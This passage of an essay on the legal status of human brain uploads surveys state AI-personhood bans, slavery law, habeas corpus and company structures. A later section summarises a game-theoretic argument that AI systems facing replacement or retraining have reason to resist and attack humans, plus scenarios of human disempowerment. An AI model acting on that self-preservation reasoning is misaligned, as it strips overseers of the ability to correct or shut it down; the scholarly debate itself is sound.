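| Utah | In force since 2024 | AI and inanimate objects, both undefined, plus nine other categories | Probably |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware and machines | Yes, wherever a statute uses the word "person" |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | Any system that can simulate humanlike thinking | Yes |

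The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, local councils, the legislature and many agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood in eleven categories of things, from artificial intelligence to weather. The last category is any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that isn't a human being, defined as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Biologists sort living organisms into domains, and software isn't an organism, so this category doesn't seem to include Nora's upload. It would also exclude her if a court somehow counted her as *Homo sapiens*.

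That leaves "artificial intelligence" and "an inanimate object". The upload's lawyer would argue that her intelligence isn't artificial, because it grew in a human head and engineers only copied it. The company's lawyer would answer that a mind running on a server is what most people mean by AI. The company would probably win, and if it didn't, it could still argue that a server is an inanimate object. Even if the upload fell outside all eleven categories, she would only escape a prohibition and would still have to find a law that makes her a person.

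The scope of Utah's prohibition is less clear. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued in a lawsuit against the state that the statute prevents courts and legislators from giving any legal right to anything outside *Homo sapiens*. But the statute defines personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of some other kind of person, which could also mean the full set of rights and obligations, so that granting only some of them would still be allowed. The history of the bill supports this narrower reading. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that one supporter said the state had other ways to protect animals, and another thought the state could give the Great Salt Lake rights without making it a person. Utah could therefore probably make it a crime to torture an upload without changing this law.

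A Utah court dismissed the lawsuit in May 2025 because it concluded that it couldn't properly decide the dispute, so the ruling doesn't settle what the statute means. A running upload who asked for her freedom would give the court a more concrete case.

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) is two sentences long and defines none of its terms. Liebman recounts that the first draft denied personhood to "animals", which would have included humans. A week later, the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, introduced a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected companies. The legislators were probably not thinking about uploads, since most of the debate concerned trees, rivers and livestock, and Nichols said farmers had brought the issue to her.

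Under the Idaho law, AI "shall not be granted personhood". An upload could reply that she was born with personhood and doesn't need it granted, but the court would again have to agree that she is Nora.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that the states with laws against AI personhood have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. Some defenders of the embryo laws argue that an embryo has the potential to become a person. Nora's preserved brain would have a similar potential if someone could scan it, and she has already been a person. No state extends the argument to preserved brains, and a legislator who believes that human life begins at conception and ends at death can consistently reject that extension.

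Tennessee's law applies most plainly to an upload. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, the state's code now excludes artificial intelligence, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from its definition of "person". An upload could hardly deny being a software program, even if she disputed being artificial. The House approved the bill by 93 votes to 2. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the sponsors' reasons, including that companies had appointed robots as chief executives and chatbots had run for office. The original bill would also have defined "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*, but the enacted version deals only with "person".

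Because Tennessee's definition of "person" excludes uploads, a company that deleted one there wouldn't commit criminal homicide, which the state defines as the unlawful killing of another person. It might commit a crime against property if the file belonged to someone else. But the definition applies only to the state's statutes. The legislature could still protect uploads by name, and unlike Utah's law, the definition doesn't restrict what the courts may recognise outside those statutes.

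The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go furthest. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. That comes close to describing an upload. The bill declares all such systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law and forbids treating them as conscious. They couldn't own property, marry or manage a company. Whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating an upload would own everything the upload earned.

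The bill also makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm the system causes, and it defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls or operates the system. This answers a reasonable worry that companies will blame their software for accidents. If the company that runs Nora's upload decides what she does, it should pay when she injures someone. But the bill would give the company a strong reason to control her closely, because it would be liable even for harm she caused on her own initiative.

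If Ohio's *House Bill 469* passed, a court there couldn't find that an upload was suffering, however good the evidence was. Utah's law is milder in this respect because it doesn't address consciousness. The Ohio bill was still in committee in April 2026 and will lapse at the end of the year if it doesn't pass.

Other measures have done less than headlines suggest. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition in 2023 and passed only a general definition of "person", though the state is often listed as having a ban. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the record in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026), which ends on 21 April, shows no enactment. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's eleven categories.

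The Regulatory Review criticises these laws for having no expiry date, because science may change. It goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote, although uploads couldn't vote for the repeal. An upload who had rights in one state could also lose some of them if her employer chose to move her file to a data centre in another.

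### Would a ban on slavery protect her?

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1865, provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States", except as punishment for a crime. It binds private owners as well as governments. It forbids a practice and, as a commentary from Marquette University Law School notes, doesn't mention persons or citizens.

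In 2011 the animal rights group PETA and several individuals used this wording to sue SeaWorld on behalf of five captive orcas. In *Tilikum v. Sea World* (2012), a federal court in California dismissed the case. It held that the amendment applies to "persons, and not to non-persons such as orcas", and gave several reasons:

- An 1864 dictionary defined slavery as the subjection of one person to the will of another.
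- The Supreme Court had said that servitude can be "involuntary" only for human beings.
- The exception for punishment makes sense only for those whom a court can convict of a crime.
- The Emancipation Proclamation freed "persons held as slaves".

The court used "humans" and "persons" interchangeably. It didn't have to choose between them because orcas are neither. Nora's upload may be a person without being biologically human. She can refuse to work in plain English, so her servitude can be involuntary in the ordinary sense. She can also understand a criminal law and break it. Two of the court's reasons therefore favour her if a judge considers why the court gave them. The Supreme Court's words about human beings count against her, as does the court's remark that the amendment isn't open to expansive interpretation.

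The Thirteenth Amendment's protection can't depend on whether state law already recognizes her as a person, though the company might argue that it does. If it did, a state could bring slavery back by declaring that the people it enslaved weren't persons. Before the Civil War, the law treated enslaved people as property but punished them as persons when that was convenient. Liebman cites *United States v. Amy* (1859), in which Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a law against stealing mail, while her owner kept his property rights in her. The amendment freed enslaved people even though they lacked full legal personhood.

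But under *Tilikum*, the Thirteenth Amendment's protection does depend on being a person in some more basic sense, and federal judges would have to decide whether an upload is one. Tennessee's definition wouldn't bind them, because a state can't decide what the federal Constitution means. Congress might settle the matter sooner, since the amendment lets it pass laws to enforce the ban on slavery, although a court could strike down a law that defined "slavery" too broadly.

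The 1926 Slavery Convention has a similar gap. It defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Allain explains in *Slavery Convention* that the treaty aimed to end slavery in fact as well as in law. The words "or condition" fit that aim because they can cover someone whom no law calls a slave. The company can sell, lend, use and destroy Nora's upload, so it exercises every power an owner has. She therefore fits the definition if she is "a person", a term the treaty leaves undefined. The convention also works through governments, which promise to impose severe penalties, so she couldn't gain her freedom simply by invoking it in court.

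A 1956 supplementary treaty bears on Hanson's suggestion that debt could replace slavery. It forbids debt bondage, in which a debtor pledges her own services, or those of someone under her control, and either their reasonable value doesn't go toward the debt or the work has no time limit. Suppose the company says the upload owes it $2 million for the scan. She works 2,000 hours a year and earns $20 an hour above her running cost. If all of that goes toward the debt, she is free after 50 years, ignoring interest. If the company credits her with only $5 an hour and keeps the rest, she needs 200 years, and the arrangement meets the treaty's definition of debt bondage.

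The phrase about services of someone under the debtor's control could also apply to a person who borrows money and pledges the work of her future copies. Here too, the copies are protected only if they count as persons.

### Asking a court to release her

Habeas corpus is a procedure by which a prisoner, or someone acting for her, can make a jailer justify holding her. The Nonhuman Rights Project used it on behalf of Happy, an elephant who lived alone at the Bronx Zoo. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against Happy, 5 to 2. The majority held that the procedure protects the liberty of human beings. It worried about what a different ruling would mean for pets and farm animals, and it observed that Happy would only move from one enclosure to another. Judge Rowan Wilson argued in dissent that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, who otherwise had few or no legal rights.

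Other courts have followed the majority. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants in 2025 (Smithsonian Magazine, *Elephants Aren't People and Can't Sue to Leave a Zoo*). The court said the question "boils down to whether an elephant is a person" (quoted by CBN). A Pennsylvania judge dismissed a similar petition for five other elephants (Keane 2026, *Judge Again Rejects Elephant 'Personhood' Bid*).

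Nora's upload would have a stronger case than Happy. A New York appeals court rejected a chimpanzee's petition in 2014 partly because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Liebman considers this inconsistent, since the law treats infants as persons even though they can't bear duties either. The upload could bear them, because she could sign contracts, pay damages and obey a court order. She could also tell the judge what she wants, whereas people disagreed about what would be best for Happy. Her case wouldn't raise the fear of upsetting agriculture, although a state whose economy ran on owned uploads would fear much the same disruption.

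But none of this helps an upload if "human being" in the New York ruling means a living member of the species. In Utah, a judge who granted the petition might also be recognising personhood in a category where state law forbids it.

Release would be complicated even if she won. Like Happy, she would need somewhere else to live, because an upload that nobody runs isn't free in any useful sense. The company could also hand over a copy and keep the original running. The judge would have to decide what should happen to every other copy, including saved files that nobody has started, and ordering the company to delete them would hardly protect them.

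### Borrowing the personhood of a company

When Idaho debated its law, Senator Michelle Stennett asked why a company could be a person if an animal couldn't. The standard answer among legal scholars is that anything can be a person if the law gives it rights and duties, which follows from John Chipman Gray's 1909 definition of a person as a subject of legal rights and duties. A company doesn't need feelings to qualify, because its personhood is a tool that lets many people own property, make contracts and face lawsuits under one name.

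Company personhood therefore proves that the law can treat something nonhuman as a person, but the same status would protect an upload less than it might seem. Shareholders own a company and can sell it, split it up or dissolve it, and nobody calls this slavery. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, whose theory Liebman describes, treats personhood as a bundle of separate items. Some let a person act, such as the ability to make contracts. Others protect her, such as safety from violence and from being someone's property. Companies have most of the first kind but can still be owned, whereas Nora's upload most needs the second kind.

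The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could in practice use a company's legal powers without any change in the law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American business that its members run under a private agreement. A person founds an LLC as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, transfers money to the company, and then resigns. The company now has no members, but it can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program makes its decisions.

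Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the founder can change in the operating agreement.

If Nora had set up such a company before she died, it could own her preserved brain, the scan, the servers and her savings, and follow the upload's instructions. This would solve more of her problems than any other arrangement in present law. In practice she would own her house again and control her own file, and the company could sue anyone who stole the file.

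Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts wouldn't accept this reading, because legislators wrote these statutes for businesses that people own and run. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks the method would work and is alarmed by it. He expects criminals to use companies run by algorithms, since nobody could go to prison for what the companies do, and he doubts that states would stop this, because they compete to attract company registrations. His worry is less serious for an upload than for an ordinary program, because an upload can fear punishment. But a court can't easily imprison an upload either, and a copy of her could carry on elsewhere.

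No court is known to have ruled on a memberless company run by software. The new laws affect such companies differently. Utah's law forbids recognising AI as a person, but in this arrangement the company is the person and the upload only instructs it. Idaho's law protects business entities that the state recognised before July 2022, which could mean either types of company or individual companies. Liebman notes Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates and should be repealed. Ohio's bill would block this arrangement by voiding any appointment of an AI system as a manager "or similar role".

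A company would also protect the upload only indirectly. If someone tortured her, the company could claim for damage to its property, but its loss might be small even if her suffering was terrible. The arrangement could also fail if the agreement requires the company to obey "the upload of Nora" and ten copies of her disagree. To avoid this, a founder would have to specify which copy decides, and the other copies would then belong to a company which that copy controls.

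### Sandberg's rule for early and uncertain cases

The first uploads may be too damaged to speak for themselves, and judges may have no good evidence about what they feel. Anders Sandberg proposes in "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014) that people at this stage should assume a simulated brain could have every mental property of the original, and treat it accordingly. A simulated mouse would get the care that laboratory rules require for a real mouse. If it feels nothing, the researchers have wasted some effort, but wrongly assuming that it feels nothing could mean torturing an animal. Researchers can follow this approach without first solving the problem of consciousness, and ethics committees already know how to apply the rules for mice.

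A simulation makes some of this care easier. Researchers could block pain signals in the model without a drug's side effects, and could save its state and pause it, which is less final than death. So if a human upload woke up confused or in distress, it may be better to pause her and keep the file until someone knows how to help than to delete her and try again.

Sandberg's rule would require the company to treat Nora's upload like a human patient from the start. The company would need her earlier consent. If she couldn't make decisions, someone independent would have to make them for her, as a guardian does for a patient with brain damage. A research hospital could adopt such rules now without deciding whether she is legally a person. The Ohio bill instead declares every such system nonsentient in advance.

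Sandberg's rule is easier to accept for a few experiments than for an economy. A laboratory that saves a hundred failed versions of Nora only has to pay for storage. A firm that starts a million copies a day would have to treat each as a possible human being, and its owners would dispute that. The rule also doesn't settle who gets the house. A judge can give an upload the benefit of the doubt about pain with little harm to anyone but the company, but doing the same about Nora's property would take it away from a widower.

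The Regulatory Review suggests a way to keep laws against AI personhood from outlasting the evidence for them. A state could let its law expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or require them to review it when a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed. The United Kingdom's animal sentience law names the animals it covers, and ministers can add others without a new act of Parliament. A scientific review could take years, and a company can copy an upload in minutes. A temporary rule forbidding companies to inflict pain on uploads or delete their only copy would protect Nora's upload while legislators decided.

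## Rights to own, contract and sue without citizenship

A legislature might want to give Nora's upload more than a temporary rule against pain and deletion, but not be ready to make her a citizen. It could give her what lawyers call private-law rights, without a vote or public benefits. She could then own property, make contracts and sue, as a foreign company can in an American court. These rights would let her keep her wages, rent her own hardware, and sue a company that broke its agreement with her or damaged her mind.

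Of the six control rights, this status would give her power over her income and most of her actions. The right to sue for injury would also partly protect her from pain, unwanted editing and deletion. Copying is a harder case, and the main defenders of this position would not let AI systems copy themselves freely.

### Hanson's case for shared institutions

Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads would be less likely to seize human property if they used the same markets and courts as humans. As an analogy, he said that short people don't band together to kill tall people partly because they have tall friends, and partly because blond people might be next and nobody knows where the killing would end. He warned against treating uploads as property because slaves have no such ties to their masters.

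Hanson therefore wants uploads to live and work among humans, and to lend and sell to each other through the same institutions they use with humans. An upload who helped to cancel all debts to humans would then weaken the rules that protect her own savings. He warns against banishing uploads to space or the seas and against taxing them especially heavily, so his own proposal to tax uploads and compensate those who lose out would need a moderate rate.

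The comparison with short people has a weakness, because short people have little in common except their height. A million copies of one lawyer would share most of their memories and could plan a revolt much more easily. Friendship with humans would also be difficult for uploads who run a thousand times faster, since a one-minute phone call would feel like 17 hours. Shared ownership doesn't depend on conversation, so it may be the more reliable part of Hanson's argument.

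Contracts with copies need special rules. If a copy could borrow money, spend it and then stop running, nobody would lend to her. Hanson suggests lenders could refuse credit to a copy if another member of her clan, the group of copies made from the same person, had deliberately defaulted, or they could lend to the clan as a whole. The law could also hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does, and clans could insure themselves against the fines. This would make copies worth suing, but a copy might have to pay for the actions of someone who split from her years ago.

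### A game between humans and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein turn the idea of peace through trade into a formal model. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans, can plan strategically, and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Under present law, such a system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist.

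The model treats humans as one player and AIs as another. For humans, "attacking" means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

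If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so do the AIs. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than having to defend.

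Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect deletion. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, would be enough. Suppose that under such protections, when humans exploit AIs that don't fight back, humans get 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. This is a kind of peace, but it depends on the exact payoffs. If humans could gain only 3,999 by attacking, giving up the necessary 1,000 would put them below the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that costs humans money as long as they keep it.

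### From one conflict to repeated trade

Humans and AIs couldn't escape the dilemma by signing a peace treaty, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs for a single sale:

| | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
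|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One side cheats | Cheat 5, other side 0 | 2 each |
| Both cheat | 1 each | 1 each |

Each side does better by cheating unless the other can sue for breach of contract, so without contracts they don't trade. A sale earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but sales can be repeated. After 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would prefer to keep trading.

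Peace is harder to sustain than this calculation suggests. In the model, a player who attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, whatever it earned before. A real attacker would keep its earlier profits and compare the gains from attacking with those from future trade. Both sides would therefore always have to expect at least 1,667 more sales. Salib and Goldstein say that if players value future gains less, they generally just need more sales. But if each sale has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected value of all future sales is below 5,000, and no number of sales is enough to keep the peace.

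Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars and expropriations could happen at digital speed, so a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Long-term trade would then be much less certain for humans, because many more things could go wrong between one purchase and the next.

Even when trade is worth more, each side should attack if it expects the other to. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose trade only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a side needs to be only 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights before AIs become dangerous. Humans would give something up by doing so, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

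There is some evidence that economic ties reduce violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to uploads, who could copy themselves and might have to fear that an owner would delete them. But the trial supports Hanson's hope that owning investments in each other's success would help keep the peace, even if the two sides seldom worked together.

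### Which steps apply to uploads

The legal starting point is the same for an upload, since a company that owns her can delete her or edit her until she obeys. The argument also works whether or not she is conscious, because it depends only on how she behaves. That is useful when so many people doubt that an upload could feel anything. A company couldn't defend itself against a claim for unpaid wages by telling jurors that she feels no pain.

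Nora's upload loves her husband and wouldn't want to destroy humanity, so her motives differ from those the model assumes. Suppose uploads value a successful attack at 2,000 instead of 5,000. They would then leave humans alone if humans left them alone. But humans would still attack, because they would get 5,000 by controlling the uploads and 3,000 by leaving them free. The uploads would get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise, so their goodwill wouldn't prevent a conflict while humans still profited from owning them.

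Salib and Goldstein's argument covers only minds strong enough to threaten humans but not strong enough to defeat them easily. It doesn't cover an upload alone on a company's server, which couldn't fight back. It might cover a large clan with access to many companies' computers. A clan might also act as a single player, as the model assumes, but uploads of thousands of different people probably wouldn't, since some would warn their human relatives about a revolt.

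Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves or improve their own abilities, and would limit their privacy, because these rights could help them overpower humans. They suggest that limiting privacy might not wrong an AI that doesn't value it. Nora's upload does value it, and she also remembers being free to learn whatever she liked. Limits on copying are easier to defend, because she could never copy herself as a human.

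Salib and Goldstein think humans could still find paid work even if AIs were better at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for more valuable work.

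Comparative advantage might protect biological humans for a long time because they don't run on chips. It might do nothing for uploads, since hiring one would use up the chips the AI is trying to save.

### Why owners would resist

Giving uploads these rights could make society richer but the uploads' owners poorer. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a follow-up to Salib and Goldstein's article, argues that unfree workers put in less effort, invent less and often end up in the wrong jobs. It cites a study that found that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. But it also says unfree labour was often immensely profitable for those who controlled it, which gave them a strong reason to defend it.

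Windfall Trust suggests that companies could receive a share of their creations' earnings, much like the royalty that could repay an upload's trainer. It also compares what everyone else would lose by granting these rights with what they would gain from faster growth. If free AIs took half of all resources, everyone else would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise be. If freedom raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, that would take about 72 years. Few owners would wait that long, and most voters would die before then.

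A company that voluntarily freed its uploads would bear the whole cost, while everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk of revolt. A legislature would therefore have to require companies to free them, and would face less opposition if it acted before anyone had invested in owning uploads. Public opinion could also be an obstacle. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that builds on Salib and Goldstein's work, predicts that giving legal rights to AIs that show signs of conflicting goals would be very unpopular.

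### Bargaining at running cost

Salib and Goldstein assume that each side gains 3 from every sale. At the subsistence wages Hanson expects, nearly all the gain would go to an upload's clients. If she gained only 0.03 from a sale, she would need about 167,000 sales to earn as much as a successful attack would bring. She would therefore have only a weak reason to keep the peace, even though her clients would have a strong one. Contracts could end slavery but leave a large population of uploads with little to lose.

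The right to sue would still be worth having. Suppose a firm underpays a million copies by one cent an hour each. None of them could afford to sue over so little, but together they lose $10,000 an hour. Because they all have the same contract, a court could settle their claims in a single case. Copies could therefore enforce their contract more easily than a million workers with different contracts could, but suing wouldn't get them better terms.

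Salib and Goldstein also offer a reason for peace that doesn't depend on wages. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% on average, so both would do better with a settlement that gave each more than that. But this wouldn't protect uploads with no chance of winning a war, because they couldn't demand anything.

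### Could uploads buy most of the world?

Humans could also lose their dominant position without a war. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans keep their legal rights but their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls. If uploads started with 1% of all wealth and doubled it every month, while humans doubled theirs every two months, uploads would own half of all wealth after a little over 13 months.

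Humans would have about 99 times their original wealth. They could slow the change by investing in the fastest-growing companies, as Hanson advised. But someone without investments would get none of this growth, and might have to compete with uploads for land and electricity.

Windfall Trust would tax and redistribute large fortunes, whether humans or AIs owned them. Salib and Goldstein would also forbid AIs to spend their wealth on weapons or political influence, with penalties based on how much the purchase would help them gain power. These rules would be easier to enforce against uploads who have property to lose. The tax should apply to everyone above the same level of wealth, because taxing only uploads would give them a common grievance, which Hanson wanted to avoid.

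### Two historical half-measures

Roman masters often let a slave manage a fund called a peculium, which could include money, a shop or even other slaves. The fund made the slave useful in business, because people who traded with him could sue his master for debts up to its value. Some slaves used their savings to buy their freedom. But the fund legally belonged to the master, who could take it back. Married women in England later gained much stronger rights. Under common law, a husband owned his wife's wages, and she generally couldn't make contracts or sue in her own name. The Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 and 1882 let wives keep their earnings, own property, make contracts and sue, although women couldn't vote for Parliament until 1918.

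An account that a company lets its upload use would be like a peculium, the property a Roman master let a slave manage. It might make her work harder and give her some comfort, but the company could empty it whenever it liked. England's Married Women's Property Acts gave wives rights they could enforce against their own husbands, and those rights lasted for decades before women could vote, so private-law rights can survive without political rights. But many of the men who elected Parliament wanted to protect their daughters' property, whereas few voters would have a relative among a million copies of one lawyer.

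### When the danger passes

Rights that exist to keep humans safe may not last if humans stop being afraid. Salib and Goldstein partly accept this. They expect humans to override AIs' rights if AIs attack people despite having them, and they think this would have "lower moral stakes" because the rights were meant to protect humans. The same reasoning gives little protection to a harmless upload. A frightened upload on a company's server needs the law's help more than a powerful clan of uploads does, but has less to offer in return.

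Other writers want to base rights on what the rights-holder is. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares corporate-style personhood with recognition as a natural person, the status humans have. It suggests that a stable legal status could encourage advanced AIs to cooperate, though recognition wouldn't entitle them to do whatever they liked. Alexander and Simon (2026) explain in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the difference matters because a state creates companies and may dissolve them, but it merely recognises natural persons and may not revoke their basic rights.

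Natural personhood would give an upload a much safer position, and she has a better claim to it than an AI does because she remembers having it. The law could recognise her basic rights because of what she is and still limit copying or large purchases of computing power for public safety.

Critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari worry that rights would prevent humans from switching off a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon answer that pausing a mind is different from destroying it, because a mind whose saved state is intact can be restarted. They compare a pause to quarantine or detention before trial. A court that followed a fair procedure could allow a pause to prevent serious harm, but permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

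They think a pause is milder than detention in one respect, because a human prisoner experiences the confinement and loses years of life, whereas a paused mind experiences nothing. This is less true of an upload with a human family. If a court paused Nora's upload for ten years, she would wake no older, but her husband would have aged ten years or might have died.

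## Citizenship under changed rules: the proposals of Shulman and Bostrom

An upload with private-law rights can own a house and sue a company, but she has no vote, and nobody has to support her when her savings run out. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary digital mind in a worse position. She thinks much like an ordinary adult and lives under laws, markets and social norms, but she has no say over them. Her maker doesn't let her form political opinions because they might anger some customers.

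Citizenship would give Nora's upload a say in politics, but if she can copy herself, there could soon be a million of her with the same claim to citizenship. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagines a self-aware machine that claims the right to copy itself, citing a Supreme Court case that called procreation a basic civil right. Its copies then ask for representation in Congress and the right to vote. Granting both the right to copy and the right to vote would overwhelm the political system, so Calo asks which one the law should take away.

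In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom look for rules that would limit both rights without abolishing either. They added to these proposals in a later list, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*.

### Equal status without identical rules

Shulman and Bostrom adopt two principles. Under "substrate non-discrimination", two beings that work in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under "ontogeny non-discrimination", how they came into existence makes no difference either. Nora's upload would therefore matter as much as Nora did, although the upload runs on silicon and came from a scanner.

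Mathers points out in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that the substrate principle protects only minds that have the same experience as ours. Someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could therefore accept the principle and still give uploads no protection.

Equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that should perhaps go to the younger of two patients, because she would benefit more. They also think a state could have practical reasons to give less political power to copies that someone mass-produced illegally.

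States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, so they might try to favour humans over uploads in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom answer that this reasoning wouldn't justify excluding digital minds who work in a society and belong to it. The case for excluding Nora's upload is especially weak, because the upload remembers being a citizen and has a husband in that society. They also ask whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

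Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for uploads by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. Suppose people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Some would have far more children than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Most societies would then limit how fast people could have children. If that limit would be fair to humans, a similar limit could be fair to uploads.

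### What happens in twenty months

Suppose a country divides $10 trillion a year equally among one billion humans. It then makes one million uploads full citizens, and their number doubles every month. Hanson told Gizmodo that an upload economy could grow that fast.

| Months | Uploads | Equal share per year | Humans' share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $9,990 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32 million | $9,690 | 96.9% |
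| 10 | 1.02 billion | $4,941 | 49.4% |
| 15 | 32.8 billion | $296 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1.05 trillion | $9.53 | 0.1% |

The uploads outnumber the humans after about 10 months. After 20 months, an equal share is about $9.50 a year. No human could live on that, and if an upload costs $1 an hour to run, it would cover less than ten hours. After the eighth month, the payment is less than a year's running cost, so nobody would make a copy just to collect it. But people would still make copies who could earn a wage.

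The fund might grow, since more workers produce more. If each new upload brought in an extra $100 a year in tax, the equal share after 20 months would be about $109. As the population grows, the share approaches the tax each additional upload brings in. That amount will be small if wages barely cover running costs, unless the state heavily taxes the people who own the hardware and land.

Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year, so nearly all the money would go to digital minds.

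Mathers objects that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A state could likewise pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive.

This is a good answer to the claim that everyone must get the same $9.50, but it doesn't make the fund large enough. Suppose the cost of running an upload fell to $10 a year. Paying each human $10,000 and each upload $10 would cost $20.5 trillion in the twentieth month and $31 trillion in the next. Any payment that covers an upload's needs will eventually exhaust the fund if anyone may create more uploads.

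The uploads also wouldn't have to accept the fund's rules. With 99.9% of the votes, they could rewrite tax and property law and legally take the humans' savings.

### Bonds, quotas and shared votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest several ways to limit these effects. The state could require anyone who makes a copy to post a bond, a deposit large enough to meet the copy's needs. It could issue a fixed number of copying permits. Or it could let people copy themselves but make them share their votes with their copies.

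The right size for a bond depends on what the money earns. At 5% interest, a bond of $175,200 would pay a running cost of $1 an hour forever. If invested money doubled every month, $730 would be enough, so bonds would hardly slow copying during the boom. If the boom ended, $730 would keep a copy running for only a month. The state would also have to decide who gets the money if the copy stops running, because returning it to her maker would give him a reason to delete her.

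Permits would limit the number of uploads more directly. If the state let that number grow by only 1% a year, uploads wouldn't outnumber the billion humans for about 700 years. But scarcity would keep their wages far above their running costs, so every illegal copy would be profitable. Bostrom and Shulman want regulators to consider each copy's welfare as well as the number of copies. They think the law must prevent the creation of minds who wouldn't have good enough lives, because firms and governments may lack the sympathy parents usually feel for their children.

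With shared votes, Nora's upload and her first copy would have half a vote each. If the copy then made 999 more copies, those 1,000 uploads would share the copy's half, and Nora's upload would keep her half. Nobody could gain votes or reduce a relative's vote by copying herself. In the example, a trillion uploads would still have a million votes after 20 months.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that democracies assume people are easy to count, whereas a digital person might split into many and later merge again. Under an ordinary headcount, a clan could gain votes by multiplying before an election and then delete the extra voters afterwards. Sharing would also prevent this, because the clan's total vote would stay the same. The state would still need a rule for a deleted copy's share, because returning it to her maker would create another reason to delete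 her.

Elections need some rule of this kind even if every copy lives well. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. Otherwise the party with the most hardware could make enough supporters to win.

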